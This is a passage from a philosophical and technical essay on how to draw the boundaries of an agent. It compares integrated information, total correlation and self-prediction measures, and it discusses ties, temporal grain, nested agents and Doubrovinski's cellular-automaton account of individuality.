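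The results match ordinary judgment quite well. The path straight to the balloon is over 900 times more probable if the triangle is an agent. But the last two rows give different answers for the same path, depending on whether the observer's list of possible agents includes some that change their minds. Orseau and colleagues accept this because they set out to define agency relative to an observer's background knowledge.

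Their method also assumes that someone has already separated the system from its surroundings. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) makes a similar assumption. It defines an agent by starting from a "distinguished entity" and adding perception, action and a goal, and it allows any goal. An analyst could use Orseau and colleagues' method to draw boundaries by applying it to every candidate and picking the one that is most clearly an agent. But each candidate has its own inputs and outputs, so the probabilities would describe different data. Candidates that act more often would also tend to have an advantage, because the evidence adds up with every action.

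### What a maximization rule has to fix

Any rule that identifies the agent as the highest-scoring candidate needs a list of candidates, a measure, a grain, a way to settle ties, and a decision about whether agents can overlap.

The choice of candidates can determine the result. Under IIT, every set of units is a candidate, including all of them together. In the scheme of Krakauer and colleagues, an individual must have an environment, so the whole collection isn't a candidate. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that this leaves 2ⁿ − 2 possible divisions of *n* variables. If the model contains only a heater and a room, the scheme excludes the two together, which is the set that won under IIT.

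The effect of **the measure** is clear from the network where A and B copy each other and C copies A. Under the 2023 formula, φs picks {A, B}. Another possible measure is total correlation, which is how much the uncertainty about the separate units exceeds the uncertainty about all of them together:

$$TC(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. For two units, total correlation equals mutual information, so after one update from random states it is again 0 bits for {A, B} and 1 bit for {B, C}. The total correlation of all three units is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

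Organismal individuality, which measures how well a set predicts its own future, gives yet another ranking. Its ranking also depends on whether the analyst looks at the first update or at later ones, when C always matches B.

| Candidate | φs | Total correlation | Self-prediction, first update | Self-prediction, later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| {A, C} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
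| {B, C} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each measure detects something real. Total correlation finds units with a shared history, self-prediction finds sets that carry their own state forward, and φs finds units that influence one another. Someone still has to decide which of these matters for agents. Proponents of IIT defend φs by appealing to the essential properties of experience, but agency has no comparable list of agreed axioms, and none of these measures refers to goals.

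In the last column, {A, C} predicts its own future as well as {A, B} does, although A gets no input from C. Watching the network run can't separate the two sets, because B and C always agree. An experimenter could separate them by changing B and C one at a time and seeing which change affects A. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) proves more generally that two systems can go through the same states and still contain different individuals, so a measure that uses only observations will miss some boundaries. He also proves that knowing which units can affect which others isn't enough on its own to find them.

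The table also shows why a rule needs a way to settle ties. Adding a unit never lowers total correlation, so the set of all units always has the highest score, though other sets may share it. Here {B, C} and {A, B, C} tie at 1 bit. An analyst who prefers the smaller set would choose {B, C}, and one who prefers the larger would choose the whole network. IIT's own procedure drops tied sets that overlap. Every other set here has a total correlation of zero, so the procedure would find nothing.

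**Grain** also affects where the boundary falls. If the analyst records the network only at every second update, A always repeats its own state, and so does B. The pair, whose members depended on each other, becomes two separate units, each with a φs of 1. IIT settles this by choosing the time step with the highest φs, which restores the pair. Krakauer and colleagues say that time scale is critical to their approach too, because the regularities they look for disappear over very short or very long intervals. They hope the search itself will show which scale is right.

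For agents, it isn't obvious that one scale should exclude the others. A tennis player returns a serve in half a second and trains for a championship over several years, and she pursues goals at both scales.

### Agents inside agents

The remaining choice is whether two agents can overlap. An immune cell chases bacteria inside a woman who works for a steel company. The cell, the woman and the company all seem to act toward ends, and the cell is part of the woman, who is part of the company. A rule that bans overlap would allow at most one of them to be an agent. If the woman scored highest, the cell would not be an agent however well it hunted, and if the company scored highest, none of its employees would be.

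IIT's proponents can defend the ban on overlap for consciousness by pointing out how strange it would be to have billions of subjects in one head, but this strangeness mostly disappears for agency. When a woman signs a contract for her company, the same hand movement helps her keep her job and helps the company buy ore. Courts can hold both her and the company responsible without contradiction. Krakauer and colleagues therefore allow individuals to be nested, like organelles in cells or ants in colonies. They point out that a human body contains about 37 trillion microbes and 30 trillion human cells.

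Dropping the ban altogether would bring back Unger's problem, since the woman minus one skin cell would also be an agent, and so would billions of similar sets. A rule could avoid this by keeping every local maximum, as Marshall and colleagues did with the yeast proteins. This removes near-copies with lower scores but can keep a cell, a person and a company. The analyst then has to choose which sets to compare each candidate with. One option is to use only sets that differ from it by a single unit. The most extreme option, which the exclusion postulate requires, is to use every set that overlaps it.

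Doubrovinski's method handles nesting in another way. He studies cellular automata, grids of simple cells that all follow the same rule. To test whether a later region of the grid descends from an earlier one, he considers possible changes to the earlier region's contents. The later region is a descendant if a short program can locate it and if, for at least three-quarters of those changes, its contents are enough to identify the change to within *k* bits.

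With a low threshold *k*, the test requires descendants to preserve almost everything, and a high one allows more loss. Doubrovinski varies the threshold and records where individuals appear, merge and split, so the result is a nested family of individuals rather than a single one. He notes that without some constraint, the whole grid would trivially be one individual.

### When a small change moves the boundary

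Suppose a team of five has a score of 1.00 and the same team plus an outside consultant has a score of 0.99. If one more weekly meeting raises the second score to 1.01, the consultant becomes part of the agent under a maximization rule, even though neither the team nor the consultant has changed much.

A better measure could not prevent tiny changes in a system from sometimes changing which set of units the rule picks. Suppose one system is turned into another by tiny steps, and the rule picks one set at the start and a different set at the end. There are only finitely many sets, and a unit is either in a set or out of it, so at least one step must change the answer. This is true of any rule that always picks exactly one definite set, whether or not it uses a maximum.

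Under IIT, such a step can end an experience, which is a large change even if nobody can observe it. For an agent, it is hard to say what would change. The team keeps doing almost the same things for the same reasons, and an observer can predict its behavior equally well with either boundary. Sharp borders are therefore less useful for agents than for conscious beings, and it is easier to accept that being part of an agent comes in degrees.

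Boundaries can also move during ordinary life. *Community First Theory* studies small groups of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, as they grow by division. Soon after division, 97% of the cells are strongly coupled to their siblings. When the group has eight cells, 27% are informationally closed, meaning that a cell's own state predicts its future about as well as its state and its siblings' states together. Some of the coupling returns before the next division. If an analyst applied a boundary rule at each moment, some of these cells would probably be separate individuals only temporarily.

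Applying the exclusion postulate to agents is awkward because a complex is a set of units in its present state, while pursuing an end takes time. Someone who plants an orchard has to exist for years to harvest the fruit. To find the agent who planted the orchard, a rule also has to connect the set it picks today with the set it picks next year. The two sets might share few units or none. In a cellular automaton, for example, a pattern can travel across the grid until it occupies entirely different cells.

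Doubrovinski builds this connection into his definition. An individual is a history of regions, each of which passes its contents on to the next with little loss, so it can survive the gradual replacement of everything in it, like the ship of Theseus. He also has a way to show how much a result depends on the threshold. In one automaton, where each cell registers whether an odd number of its neighbors are on, a square pattern with sides of *q* cells splits into four separate individuals by step *q*. The split holds over a range of thresholds that grows in proportion to *q*², so the exact threshold hardly matters for large patterns but may decide whether a small one counts as four individuals or one. However, the patterns in this automaton only copy themselves and drift apart, and the definition includes no test for whether they are pursuing a goal.
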